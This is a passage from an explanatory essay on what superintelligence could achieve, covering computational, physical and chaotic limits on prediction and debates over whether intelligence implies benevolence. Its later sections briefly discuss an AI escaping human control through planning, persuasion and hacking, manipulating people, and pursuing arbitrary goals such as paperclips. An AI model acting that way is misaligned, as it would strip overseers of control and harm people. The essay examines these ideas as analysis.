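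In November, OpenAI and Anthropic both released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that software had checked Anthropic's proof but found no public record of a full review by mathematicians. The result doesn't settle P versus NP, though Aaronson said he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far away.

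Such a proof would limit machines less than one might expect, because it would concern only the worst cases. *From AGI to ASI* points out that practical methods often need far less computing than worst-case bounds suggest. With Helsgaun's trip, for example, researchers found the best answer to a very large case of a problem that has no known efficient general method.

Good approximations are also often enough. If going straight from one town to another is never longer than a detour, known methods can quickly find a trip at most 50% longer than the shortest. A delivery company would have been happy to use Helsgaun's trip in 2003 rather than wait 14 months for a possible saving of 0.008%.

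Approximate answers don't satisfy the definition, however. A machine asked for the shortest trip is wrong if it gives one that is only nearly the shortest. For some problems, such as finding the largest group of people in a network who all know each other, even finding a decent approximation is as hard in the worst case as finding an exact answer.

### A table with every answer

Storing the answers in a table instead of computing them would take too much space, even for only the yes-or-no questions that are 300 bits long. At the usual eight bits per character, 300 bits can hold 37 characters, just enough for "Is there life anywhere outside Earth?". There are 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, texts of this length, most of them gibberish. A table with an entry for each would have about 20 billion entries for every atom in the observable universe.

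For a finite list of questions with definite answers, a correct table of answers exists in the mathematical sense, and a program that looked up the answers in it would never be wrong. The halting problem doesn't rule out such a table, but nobody could store it or know how to fill it in.

A short program can replace the table if the answers have a pattern. For example, a program can tell whether a 300-bit number is even by checking only the last bit. But most possible tables have no such pattern. There are 2ᴺ ways to fill in a table of N yes-or-no answers, and fewer than 2ᴺ⁻¹⁰ programs are more than ten bits shorter than the table, so fewer than one table in a thousand can be shortened that much. Many questions people care about, such as those in arithmetic and physics, do have answers that follow rules.

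Even a short program can take too long to produce an answer. Suppose a table lists which 300-bit programs eventually stop. A short program could replace the table if it were given the number of programs that stop, which takes at most 301 bits to write. It would run all the 300-bit programs side by side until that many had stopped, and any still running would never stop. But this would take far too long to be practical, and no general method can find the number.

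### Three ways to repair the definition

One repair is to require answers only to questions that some program can answer within a stated number of operations, such as 10²⁵. Taken literally, this includes every yes-or-no question with a definite answer, because either a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" will be right. The definition therefore has to either refer to whole classes of questions, such as all questions about round trips through up to 1,000 towns, or require a proof of limited length with each answer.

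This gives an absolute standard that doesn't mention humans. But someone has to choose the budget. If it is low enough and the questions are simple enough, a pocket calculator would pass. If it is high, a machine might fail because nobody has found the right program, even though one exists. The definition also covers only questions that contain all the information needed to answer them, which leaves out most of history, medicine and politics.

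Another way to fix the definition is to require an answer to any question that obtainable evidence can settle. This excludes the question about Caesar's hair and includes most questions in science. Evaluators would have to decide who must be able to obtain the evidence, with what resources and by when. For example, a buried clay tablet might settle a question about ancient Sumer, but only if someone digs in the right place.

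They would also have to decide how certain an answer must be to count as settled. If the evidence gives a claim only a 70% probability, the best answer is "70%". Evaluators can check many such answers together by seeing whether about 70 of every 100 claims given that probability turn out to be true. The definition also needs an exception for questions about the machine's own answers. Anyone can look at the lamp at noon, but the machine still can't give the device the right answer beforehand.

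The third repair is to require an answer to any question that humans *could* answer. If "could" allows unlimited time and paper, people could in principle answer everything a computer could, so the definition would again demand too much. If time and paper are limited, evaluators have to choose the humans, their time and their tools. The definition then becomes another comparison with humans, with questions as the tasks and no minimum margin by which the machine must outperform them.

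### Checking answers that nobody could work out

Under any of these definitions, evaluators will see answers they couldn't have found themselves, though some will still be easy to check. For example, an examiner can multiply two secret 300-digit primes, ask the machine to factor the product, and compare its answer with the original primes. Proving that something does *not* exist can be much harder, as the Swedish trip showed. Eurasia Review recommends that route-planning software tell users how much shorter the best route could possibly be.

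Formal proofs let people check much harder claims. For example, Lean checked Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, expects the methods behind that proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", as quoted by thezvi in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

Lean only checks that a proof establishes a formal statement. People still have to check that the statement means what they think it means. Anthropic acknowledges this limitation for its VP ≠ VNP proof, according to Eurasia Review. The formal statement may also be weaker than the paper's claim. Root.cz reports that the Lean version of OpenAI's 3-SAT result confirms a slightly slower running time than the paper gives, though still fast enough to refute the hypothesis.

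If a proof is in ordinary prose, experts have to read it to check it. OpenAI ran an internal model on ten research-level problems from a challenge called First Proof. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions*, it is hard to tell whether such attempts are correct without expert review. Impagliazzo thinks AI may soon do most of the solving and leave people to verify and explain the results, at least until AI improves further.

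An examiner can sometimes check a claim without understanding the reasons for it. Suppose a colour-blind examiner has a red ball and a green ball that look the same to her, and a machine claims that they differ. She hides them behind her back, swaps them or not at random, then shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the machine can't see a difference, it will be right half the time, so its chance of 20 correct answers in a row is less than one in a million. Computer scientists have proved that similar exchanges can verify much harder claims, such as who would win a game with a limited number of moves if both sides played perfectly.

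For most questions about the world, no such method exists. Evaluators can mix in questions whose answers they know, but even 300 correct answers in a row would only show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate on that kind of question is below about 1%. The machine may do worse on questions nobody can answer, since those may be harder. People can check some predictions by waiting. But if a machine predicts that a new law will reduce poverty over the next 30 years, they will have to wait that long, and they still won't know what would have happened without the law.

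## What do physics and chaos put out of reach?

A machine that has a method for answering a question still needs energy, space and time to carry it out. Physics sets a minimum for each. It also prevents anyone from measuring the present precisely enough to predict some parts of the future.

### The cost of erasing a bit

In 1961, Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information must produce heat. Suppose a memory holds one bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Its entropy, a measure of how many states it could be in, is k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Resetting the memory to 0 leaves only one possible state, so its entropy falls to zero. Total entropy can't fall on average, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. To do so at temperature T, they must absorb at least kT ln 2 of heat. At 300 kelvin (27 °C), the minimum is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules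 per bit.

Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, confirmed this with a glass bead two thousandths of a millimetre wide. A laser held the bead in water at one of two neighbouring positions, which stood for 0 and 1. To erase the bit, the researchers lowered the barrier between the positions, pushed the bead to the 0 side with a current of water, and raised the barrier again. When they did this slowly, the average heat released levelled off at Landauer's bound.

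The bound applies to erasing information, which computers can largely avoid. An AND gate loses information because an output of 0 doesn't show which inputs produced it. A NOT gate loses nothing, since flipping the output gives back the input. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can use only reversible steps, so in principle a computer need not give off any heat. In practice, as Seth Lloyd points out in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, computers make errors, and removing them means erasing bits.

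Ordinary chips will reach other limits long before Landauer's. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that the best possible chips of the current type could do about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, roughly 200 times as many as the chips of 2023. Their estimate includes the energy needed to charge a chip's wires and assumes that designers don't switch to reversible circuits.

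### How fast can a kilogram compute?

A computer works by changing from one state to another, for example by flipping a bit. According to the Margolus-Levitin theorem in quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to reach a distinguishable state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. It can therefore do at most 2E/πħ operations per second. Dividing the energy among a thousand parts doesn't raise this limit, because each part can then run at only a thousandth of the speed. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) measures the resources a computation uses as energy multiplied by time, so the same computation takes twice as long with half the energy.

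Lloyd applied the theorem to a one-kilogram computer that converts all its mass into energy. By E = mc², it has 8.99 × 10¹⁶ joules, so its maximum speed is

2 × 8.99 × 10¹⁶ / (π × 1.055 × 10⁻³⁴) ≈ 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

Hans Bremermann earlier proposed a similar limit of mc²/h, where h = 2πħ. For one kilogram this gives 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second, a quarter of Lloyd's figure, which is a small difference at this scale. Lloyd mentions criticism that Bremermann misinterpreted the uncertainty principle.

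Nobody is likely to build Lloyd's computer, since its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion. Even with one error per ten billion operations, removing the errors would take about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the Sun's output. A kilogram of ordinary matter that stored a bit on each atomic nucleus could still do about 10⁴⁰ operations per second. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity lowers the limit for Lloyd's computer by a factor of a thousand to a billion, depending on how much of the work is parallel. For ordinary matter, the reduction is at most about tenfold.

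Even the ordinary-matter computer would need reversible steps. If it erased one bit per operation at 300 kelvin, it would give off 3 × 10¹⁹ watts of heat, more than a hundred times the power of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* makes the same calculation for all the matter whose light could have reached us since the Big Bang. With density ρ and age t, this matter has an energy of about ρc² × (ct)³. Dividing by ħ gives the operations per second, and multiplying by t gives the total so far, ρc⁵t⁴/ħ. This comes to about 10¹²⁰ operations, on a memory of about 10⁹⁰ bits. If gravity can also store information, the memory might be as large as 10¹²⁰ bits.

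These numbers are small enough to rule out some kinds of omniscience. Storing the previous section's table of answers to every 300-bit question would take all the matter in the universe. An exact simulation of the universe would need at least as many operations as the universe has performed, so no computer inside the universe could run one and have capacity left over.

A machine can outperform people without going through every possibility. Claude Shannon estimated that there are about 10¹²⁰ possible games of chess, so many that a computer made of the whole universe would barely have had time to examine them all. A program on a phone can beat the world champion by examining a tiny fraction of them.

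### Memory, size and the speed of light

The Bekenstein bound limits how much information fits into a given space. A region of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits. For a one-kilogram computer ten centimetres across, the limit is about 1.3 × 10⁴² bits. Lloyd estimated that such a computer could store about 2 × 10³¹ bits, because only a black hole reaches the bound. Squeezing the kilogram into a black hole would reduce R to 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ metres and the capacity to 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits, which would fit on about 5,000 one-terabyte drives.

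No signal can travel faster than light. Ho and colleagues note that light travels only 16 centimetres during one clock cycle of Nvidia's H100 chip. A signal travelling along the Earth's surface takes at least 0.067 seconds to reach the opposite side, a delay that people barely notice but that might be noticeable to a faster mind.

In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares illustrate how much faster than a person a machine might think. Transistors can switch billions of times per second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times per second. Even if one neural signal took a thousand transistor operations in a row, a machine could think 10,000 times as fast as a person. This calculation leaves out the work of deciding whether a neuron should fire, and they don't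 offer it as a forecast.

For a machine thinking at that speed, waiting 0.067 seconds would be like a human waiting 11 minutes. A superintelligence spread across the planet might therefore work more like a group of minds sending each other messages than like a single mind.

### How far is the brain from these limits?

*Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) puts the human brain at about 10¹⁶ calculations per second, using 10 watts of power. Other estimates differ by orders of magnitude, and a brain's calculations are not the same as a chip's operations, so any comparison between the two is rough.

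| Computer | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Chips of 2023, using 10 watts | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| Human brain, using 10 watts | 10¹⁶ |
| Best possible chips of the current type, using 10 watts | 5 × 10¹⁶ |
| One kilogram of ordinary matter | 10⁴⁰ |
| One kilogram converted entirely into energy | 5 × 10⁵⁰ |

By this estimate, the brain was about 40 times as energy-efficient as the chips of 2023, and chips of the current type may never be much more than five times as efficient as the brain. But a machine can use far more power than the brain's 10 watts. A one-gigawatt data centre full of 2023 chips could do as many operations as about two million brains, and the limit for ordinary matter is 10²⁴ times the estimate for a single brain.

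This leaves enormous room for a machine to outperform humans. It doesn't show how capable such a machine would be, because a million times as much computing power doesn't necessarily make a machine a million times better at anything. Some problems may also need a different kind of computer. Quantum Frontiers' *Can AI Predict the Quantum Universe?* (2025) asks whether AI on ordinary computers can understand everything in nature, given what quantum computers can do in theory. If it can't, a superintelligence could also use a quantum computer.

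### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Predicting the future takes information about the present as well as computing power. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, imagine a machine with unlimited intelligence and computing power that still has to obey the laws of physics. They argue that it would be bad at predicting chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially.

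The main example is pinball, which *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) simplifies to a ball that bounces without friction between three round disks. Each disk has a radius (R) of 2 centimetres, and the gaps between the disks (L) are at least 5 centimetres.

The calculation follows two balls on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart:

1. The balls hit the curved surface of a disk at slightly different points, where its angle differs by at least d/R.
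2. A reflection doubles this difference, so the balls leave at an angle of at least 2d/R to each other.
3. By the time they have travelled the distance L to the next disk, they are at least 2Ld/R apart. With these measurements, that is 5d.

Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least five. If the initial error is the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, it grows like this:

| Bounces | Error |
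|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00006 mm |
| 8 | 0.04 mm |
| 10 | 1 mm |
| 12 | 2.4 cm |

After 12 bounces, the error is larger than the radius of a disk, so a player can't tell whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it. Measuring the ball's position more precisely can't help much at this point, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle means its velocity becomes less certain, and the prediction fails after a similar number of bounces.

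### Why better measurements buy so little time

Weather is also chaotic. According to Heninger and Johnson, simulations of the atmosphere do worse after about ten days than a guess based on past weather at the same place and time of year.

Suppose that errors double every day. A forecast that starts with an error e₀ has an error of e₀ × 2ᵗ after t days. If it stops being useful when the error reaches some size M, it lasts for

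t = log₂(M/e₀) days.

Making the initial error a thousand times smaller adds about 10 days, since log₂(1,000) ≈ 10. Making it a million times smaller adds about 20 days, and a billion times smaller about 30.

The real atmosphere may be even harder to predict. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow faster than errors in large ones, such as storms. Each improvement in the measurements would then extend the forecast by less than the one before. If the first improvement added five days and each later one added half as much as the previous one, the total gain could never exceed ten days.

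Machine-learning models have reopened the question of how far ahead weather can be predicted. In 2025, Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim ran GraphCast, a Google DeepMind weather model, on past weather and adjusted the starting conditions until its output matched what had happened later. This gave useful results more than 30 days ahead. Forecasters can't do the same for next month's weather because they don't yet know what it will be. The adjusted conditions helped a second model much less, so some of the adjustment probably made up for GraphCast's faults.

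Such models may also make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. Tobias Selz and George Craig found in 2023 that a machine-learning model failed to reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors seen in physics-based simulations. In a model without this growth, better measurements will seem to extend forecasts indefinitely, whether or not they really can.

Chaotic systems can still have predictable statistics. For example, we can look up how often it rains in Paris in July, even though we can't know whether it will rain there on a particular day next July. Heninger and Johnson agree that a superintelligence might be better than us at finding such statistics, but add that in some chaotic systems the statistics themselves change unpredictably.

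### Acting without a forecast

Heninger concludes that people who can't predict what will happen can't plan a strategy that works consistently. Yet he also describes how professional pinball players catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at ramps that score many points and return it safely, so it spends little time among the disks. A reviewer of *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* on LessWrong accepts his mathematics but rejects the conclusion, quoting the writer Gwern's claim that professionals can play for days without losing a ball.

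These players have chosen a plan that doesn't depend on the thirteenth bounce. Someone organising an outdoor wedding six months ahead can do the same by booking a tent. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* suggests asking a question-answering machine for plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things.

Another option is to steer the ball. Suppose a device measures its position after each bounce and nudges it back to within 1 millimetre of the planned path. If the error grows fivefold by the next bounce, it reaches 5 millimetres, and the device corrects it again. The ball can follow the plan for thousands of bounces, although the device can't predict even three bounces ahead to within a centimetre. In fusion reactors, fast control systems can hold the chaotic hot plasma in place in the same way, without predicting its motion far ahead.

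Steering works only while the controller can keep measuring and acting. A space probe that has lost contact with Earth can't receive corrections, and a government that announces a 30-year policy may not be able to adjust it every week. In cases like these, Heninger's limit on prediction also limits what a planner can achieve.

Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos in the brain might protect people from manipulation, because even a superintelligence couldn't predict exactly how a person would respond. But people manipulate each other all the time without such predictions. In the persuasion experiments described earlier, AI systems beat human experts in conversations, where a speaker can adjust to each reply. Chaos would protect people better against a plan that depended on one person's exact behaviour months later.

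Even a slight advantage in prediction can be valuable if it applies many times. Someone with a 51% chance of winning each even-money bet is still very uncertain about any single outcome, but after 10,000 independent one-dollar bets can expect to be $200 ahead and has about a 98% chance of having made money.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that small intellectual advantages can compound quickly in this way. Their example is the Spanish conquistadors, who defeated much larger societies even though their brains were no different. This is weak evidence for the power of intellect, since the Spanish also benefited from smallpox and local allies. But it does show that an attacker needs only an advantage over the defenders, not abilities near the limits of physics.

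### How much room is there above human experts?

AI Impacts, which published Heninger and Johnson's work, distinguishes three kinds of task. In tic-tac-toe, people already play perfectly. In chess, people are far from perfect and machines have overtaken them. In pinball, nobody, however intelligent, can plan more than a few bounces ahead.

A superintelligence can outperform people by a wide margin only at tasks like chess, where people fall far short of the best possible play. Arbital's exception for optimal play covers pinball as well as tic-tac-toe, because a machine that predicts 12 bounces has done as well as physics allows. Without such an exception, a single chaotic task could disqualify every machine from counting as superintelligent. Where nobody knows the limit, evaluators can't tell whether a machine with a small lead over people is close to perfect or could still be much better.

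In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Kaj Sotala accepts that prediction has real limits but sees no reason to think humans are close to them. He concludes that AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence.

Sotala draws on research into human expertise, including a list by the psychologist James Shanteau of professions whose experts perform well or badly. Chess masters, accountants and test pilots perform well, while stockbrokers, parole officers and clinical psychologists perform badly. Weather forecasters are among the good performers, even though the weather is one of the best-known chaotic systems. They make the same kind of prediction repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right.

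Experts who perform badly may have more room for improvement than their record suggests. A parole officer may never find out what became of most of the people they judged, so they learn little from experience. A machine trained on the outcomes of a million cases might do much better. But whether someone commits another crime may depend on chance events that nobody could foresee, in which case the machine would do only slightly better than the officer. The poor record of human experts fits both explanations, so someone would have to train the machine to find out which is right.

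### Experiments, materials and missing data

A superintelligence would probably run into more ordinary limits long before those of Landauer or Lloyd. In a 2024 essay, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much a little more intelligence helps when everything else stays the same. The returns are low when something other than intelligence is scarce. The limiting factors he listed were the speed of the outside world, the need for data, the complexity of some systems, the constraints that people impose and the laws of physics.

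*From AGI to ASI* has a similar table of limits. Besides fundamental physics and the limits of logic and complexity from the previous section, it includes three that affect everyday work:

| Limit | Example | What intelligence can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| The world runs in real time | A one-year trial takes a year | Choose better candidates, so that fewer trials fail |
| Moving matter takes time and energy | Putting a kilogram into orbit takes at least 30 million joules | Design rockets that waste less |
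| Information is missing or imprecise | 100 tosses show a coin's bias only to within about 10 percentage points | Find something more informative to measure |

Suppose a research project takes ten years, six of them for thinking and four for waiting for experiments. A machine that thinks a thousand times as fast needs about two days for the thinking, but the project still takes four years. No increase in thinking speed can make the project more than 2.5 times as fast.

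That calculation assumes the machine runs the same experiments as people. If each trial of a new drug takes a year and one candidate in ten works, researchers who test one at a time need ten years on average to find a drug that works. If half the candidates a machine picks work, it needs only two years on average. Intelligence can therefore save time by reducing the number of experiments needed, even if it can't shorten any of them. Researchers could also test all the candidates at once, if they had the money and enough patients.

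The same LessWrong discussion gives a real example. People can design an mRNA vaccine in two days but may take a year or more to test, manufacture and approve it. A machine that designed the same vaccine in a second would save two days. To save more, it would have to design a vaccine that needed less testing, or persuade regulators to accept less evidence.

Missing data limits a machine in a similar way. It can't determine a coin's bias to within one percentage point from 100 tosses, however cleverly it analyses them, because that would take about 10,000 tosses. But a robot with a high-speed camera might not need to know the bias, since it could watch the coin in the air and calculate how it will land. Particle physics offers fewer ways around the problem. Amodei pointed out that physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too little data from accelerators to choose between them.

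Amodei nevertheless thought that powerful AI might achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. That is about ten times the normal speed, the same factor that DeepMind's definition requires of a superintelligence. Nobody has yet measured how much of biological research is unavoidable waiting, and someone who believes that most of it is will expect a smaller increase.

### Could a superintelligence cure ageing?

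*From AGI to ASI* warns that it is hard to tell from the limits in its table whether a superintelligence could achieve a particular feat, such as curing ageing, simulating a full human brain, or restoring the pre-industrial climate and biodiversity.

No known law of physics forbids repairing an old body, and repairing one would take far less computation than Lloyd's limits allow. But we can't tell from this whether a safe and practical treatment exists, or how many decades of trials it would take to find out. Some people would have to live to 150 before anyone could be sure that a treatment lets people live that long.

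How hard it is to simulate a brain depends heavily on how chaotic neurons are. Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos might force a simulation to include individual proteins or even atoms, which could make it vastly harder. A commenter replies that a machine can do the useful things a brain does without copying its chaos, since a random number generator would serve the same purpose. Both could be right, because predicting what a particular person will think tomorrow is much harder than building a machine that thinks as well as that person.

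Restoring lost species depends on how much information about them survives. If nobody kept a sample of an extinct beetle and all its DNA has decayed, even a superintelligence could at best create a similar beetle. We can't work out from physics how many species have left enough traces to recover, so biologists would have to search museums, frozen ground and the genomes of living relatives.

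## Should a superintelligence be defined by the good it does?

Even if a machine had the abilities and the surviving traces it needed to bring back an extinct beetle, whether it tried would depend on its goals. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence leaves those goals open. Some authors think the definition should include goals, or at least that machines with good ones need their own name.

### Pearce's full-spectrum superintelligence

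The philosopher David Pearce wants to use biotechnology to end suffering in humans and other animals. Pearce (2012), in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, gives six requirements for "full-spectrum superintelligence":

- combining perceptions into a single conscious experience of the world
- having a self, or something equivalent
- taking the perspective of other minds
- telling what matters from what is trivial
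- reasoning in many states of consciousness, such as dreaming or a bat's echolocation
- the logical and mathematical thinking that IQ tests measure

Pearce thinks more computing power clearly helps only with logic and mathematics. He regards digital computers as "zombies" that process information without experiencing anything, so he would not call a computer superintelligent even if it outperformed every human at every task. He expects our descendants to become superintelligent instead, by editing their genes and adding chips to their brains, and to phase out the biological basis of suffering.

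His reason for excluding computers is speculative. He attributes unified experience to quantum effects in the brain and acknowledges that this view is not mainstream. The physicist Max Tegmark has estimated that such effects would vanish within 10⁻¹³ seconds.

Pearce's argument about benevolence doesn't depend on the quantum theory. He concedes that there is "nothing obviously incoherent about a malevolent God", or about a malevolent superintelligence. But another creature's pain is a fact about the world, and he thinks that someone who doesn't grasp what it feels like is missing part of that fact. People with mirror-touch synaesthesia can feel a stab of pain when they see someone else get cut. Pearce argues that a mind with a far stronger version of this ability would feel everyone's pain as its own, and so couldn't wantonly hurt anyone.

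However, a mind in that position could also end its discomfort by ceasing to feel other people's pain. In his July 2026 essay *Superintelligence, Superlongevity, and Superhappiness*, Pearce tentatively predicts that superintelligences will choose to remain ignorant of suffering, because understanding it deeply would drive anyone insane. This is hard to reconcile with his 2012 argument, in which understanding suffering is what makes a superintelligence kind. The superintelligences' ignorance might do no harm if they had already abolished all suffering, but they would be badly prepared if they found more on another planet.

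In the same essay, Pearce writes that he doesn't want to know what cluster headaches feel like and just wants to prevent them. If he can work to prevent a pain he has never felt, a computer that feels nothing might do so too. He accepts that someone could program a zombie to fill the universe with bliss or misery without the zombie understanding what it was doing. A machine could therefore do enormous good without being a full-spectrum superintelligence.

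### Microsoft's humanist superintelligence

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, announced a more practical version in November 2025. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) describes advanced AI that will "always work for, in service of, people and humanity more generally". Such systems would stay under human control, have limited autonomy, and mostly specialise in one field, such as medicine or energy. In *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, Albergotti (2025) reports that Microsoft will put control ahead of maximum capability.

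Suleyman keeps the word "superintelligence" for AI that goes far beyond human performance at all tasks, and he worries that nobody knows how to contain such a system. His term "humanist superintelligence" adds the requirement that the AI serve people and drops the requirement that it excel at all tasks. A system that diagnosed illnesses far better than any doctor and could do nothing else might count as a humanist superintelligence, but it wouldn't meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

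Serving people and staying under their control can conflict. A machine fully under its owner's control would design a nerve gas if ordered to. Even well-meaning owners might not know what to ask for. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer argues that people would find it hard to give a superintelligence sensible instructions, and compares the situation to humans serving ants. Ants could perhaps ask for sugar, but they couldn't ask us to move a planned car park, because they have no idea what a car park is.

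Pearce and Suleyman also disagree about whom a good machine should serve. Pearce wants to outlaw slaughterhouses, and doubts that a benevolent superintelligence would want humans to continue in their present form. Suleyman wants humanity to remain "at the top of the food chain". A machine that closed every slaughterhouse against people's wishes might meet Pearce's standard but would violate Suleyman's.

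The philosophers Price and Vold want machines to be ethically as well as cognitively superhuman. But in the University of Cambridge's *Living with artificial intelligence*, they ask whether people are ready for "ethical overlords" that stop them from behaving badly, and whether people want to live in a "well-curated moral zoo".

### What connects knowledge and goodness in God?

In traditional theology, God is both all-knowing and perfectly good. Theologians and philosophers have explained the connection in at least two ways.

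Anselm of Canterbury, an eleventh-century theologian, defined God as a being so great that nothing greater can be conceived. By this definition God must be good, because a good being is greater than an otherwise identical bad one. We can also define "superintelligence" so that only a good machine qualifies, but this doesn't make any machine good. If a company builds a brilliant and cruel machine, the definition only prevents us from calling it a superintelligence.

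The modern philosopher Richard Swinburne instead derives God's goodness from his knowledge and freedom. God knows which actions are good, and recognising that an action is good gives him a reason to do it. People often ignore such reasons because they are afraid, tired or tempted. Nothing like that influences God, so he always acts on the best reasons.

A machine doesn't get tired, but its developers give it goals, deliberately or by accident, and these could outweigh a moral reason just as temptation does in people. A superintelligence also wouldn't know everything, so it could be wrong about what is good even if its goal were to do good. If knowledge and goodness go together in a machine, the explanation must lie in how intelligence works or how people build the machine.

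### Would a superintelligence discover morality and act on it?

The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), examines an argument from Olle Häggström that intelligence alone would be enough:

1. There are objective moral truths, which don't depend on what anyone thinks.
2. These truths are knowable, so a superintelligence would know them.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it.

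It follows that a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally. The first premise is called moral realism and the third moral internalism. In a 2020 survey of philosophers who specialise in the nature of morality, 65% accepted or leaned towards realism and 41% internalism. If the two opinions were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, which would make the real share lower.

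The orthogonality thesis contradicts the conclusion. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding the means to an end. A machine could use this skill for anything, even counting the grains of sand on Boracay. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* argues that superintelligent agents could have essentially arbitrary goals, using the example of AIXI, whose method of choosing the best action works for any reward. Bostrom allows a few exceptions, such as a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

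If there are no objective moral truths, a superintelligence can't discover any, and Häggström's argument fails. But Bostrom doesn't need to deny that they exist to reject the argument. He uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain on every day except Tuesdays, and so would rather have agony next Tuesday than a mild headache next Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational, but the man could still plan his week very well. In the same way, even if every fully rational mind would grasp the moral truths, a machine might plan very well without being fully rational in this sense.

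Some evidence suggests that intelligence helps people find moral truths. In a short summary of his paper, Dung cites Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. This is weak evidence, since many of the scientists who left Germany were Jewish and had to flee, and two Nobel laureates in physics, Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, were enthusiastic Nazis. The philosopher Peter Railton, drawing partly on research into psychopaths' cognitive deficits, suggests more generally that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features depend on each other. If so, developers might find it hard to remove a machine's moral sense without damaging the rest of its intelligence.

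Even so, morality is hard for a machine to learn, because no experiment or program can confirm that a moral answer is correct.

Dung's main objection is to the use of internalism. A professor of ethics could give excellent moral advice but have no desire to follow it. Strong internalists accept that such people can exist, but deny that the professor is making a *sincere* moral judgement when he says that stealing is wrong. They would say the same of a superintelligence that said killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips. Neither refusing to call its statement a moral judgement nor refusing to call the machine superintelligent would protect anyone.

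A machine can also be motivated to do the right thing without doing it. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014) notes that Bostrom answers possible criticisms by appealing to stable, overwhelming final goals. A machine whose overwhelming goal is to make paperclips might have some motivation to act morally and still make paperclips.

### Knowing what is right without caring

Dung's reply leaves room for a middle position, in which intelligence improves a machine's moral knowledge but doesn't guarantee that the machine will act on that knowledge. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world without caring about their conclusions. Its advice could still be valuable if people could tell that it was honest. Moral knowledge would also matter for a well-meaning machine, which could do a lot of harm if it had false beliefs about what is good for people.

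Müller and Cannon (2021) object that people can question their own goals, so a superintelligence should be able to as well. They argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that the usual argument that superintelligence is dangerous uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that humans would lose control of a superintelligence requires *general* intelligence, while the orthogonality thesis concerns only *instrumental* intelligence, the skill of achieving given goals. If they are right, the two claims can't be combined into a valid argument.

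But a machine may not need general intelligence in this sense to escape human control. If it is good enough at planning, persuasion and hacking, people may be unable to stop it even if it never reflects on its goals. Dung adds that a machine could be able to reconsider its goals and still have no motive to change them. Similarly, someone who wants their football team to win has a reason not to start supporting the opponents, because their own team would then be less likely to win.

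People sometimes change even their deepest goals. Dung replies that our most basic drives, such as the need for food, don't change, and that a machine's final goal may be more like those. He also points out that humans and AI systems are very different, so intelligence and goals might be connected in us but not in them. *Superintelligence as Moral Philosopher* argues that a machine that took morality seriously could end up unable to act if it adopted several conflicting goals.

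The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible and doesn't show that dangerous goals are likely. Shuffling a pack of cards could put it in perfect order, but nobody expects that. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for defending the modest claim about possibility and then writing as if they had shown that hostile AI is likely. If Railton's argument is correct, a moral superintelligence would be the normal outcome, although an immoral one would remain possible.

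In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) are less hopeful. They consider three ways intelligence might lead to better behaviour: the machine might find cooperation useful, have a lasting benevolent disposition, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They judge each one either insufficient or unlikely unless developers deliberately design for it. Cooperation, for instance, lasts only as long as the machine gains from it.

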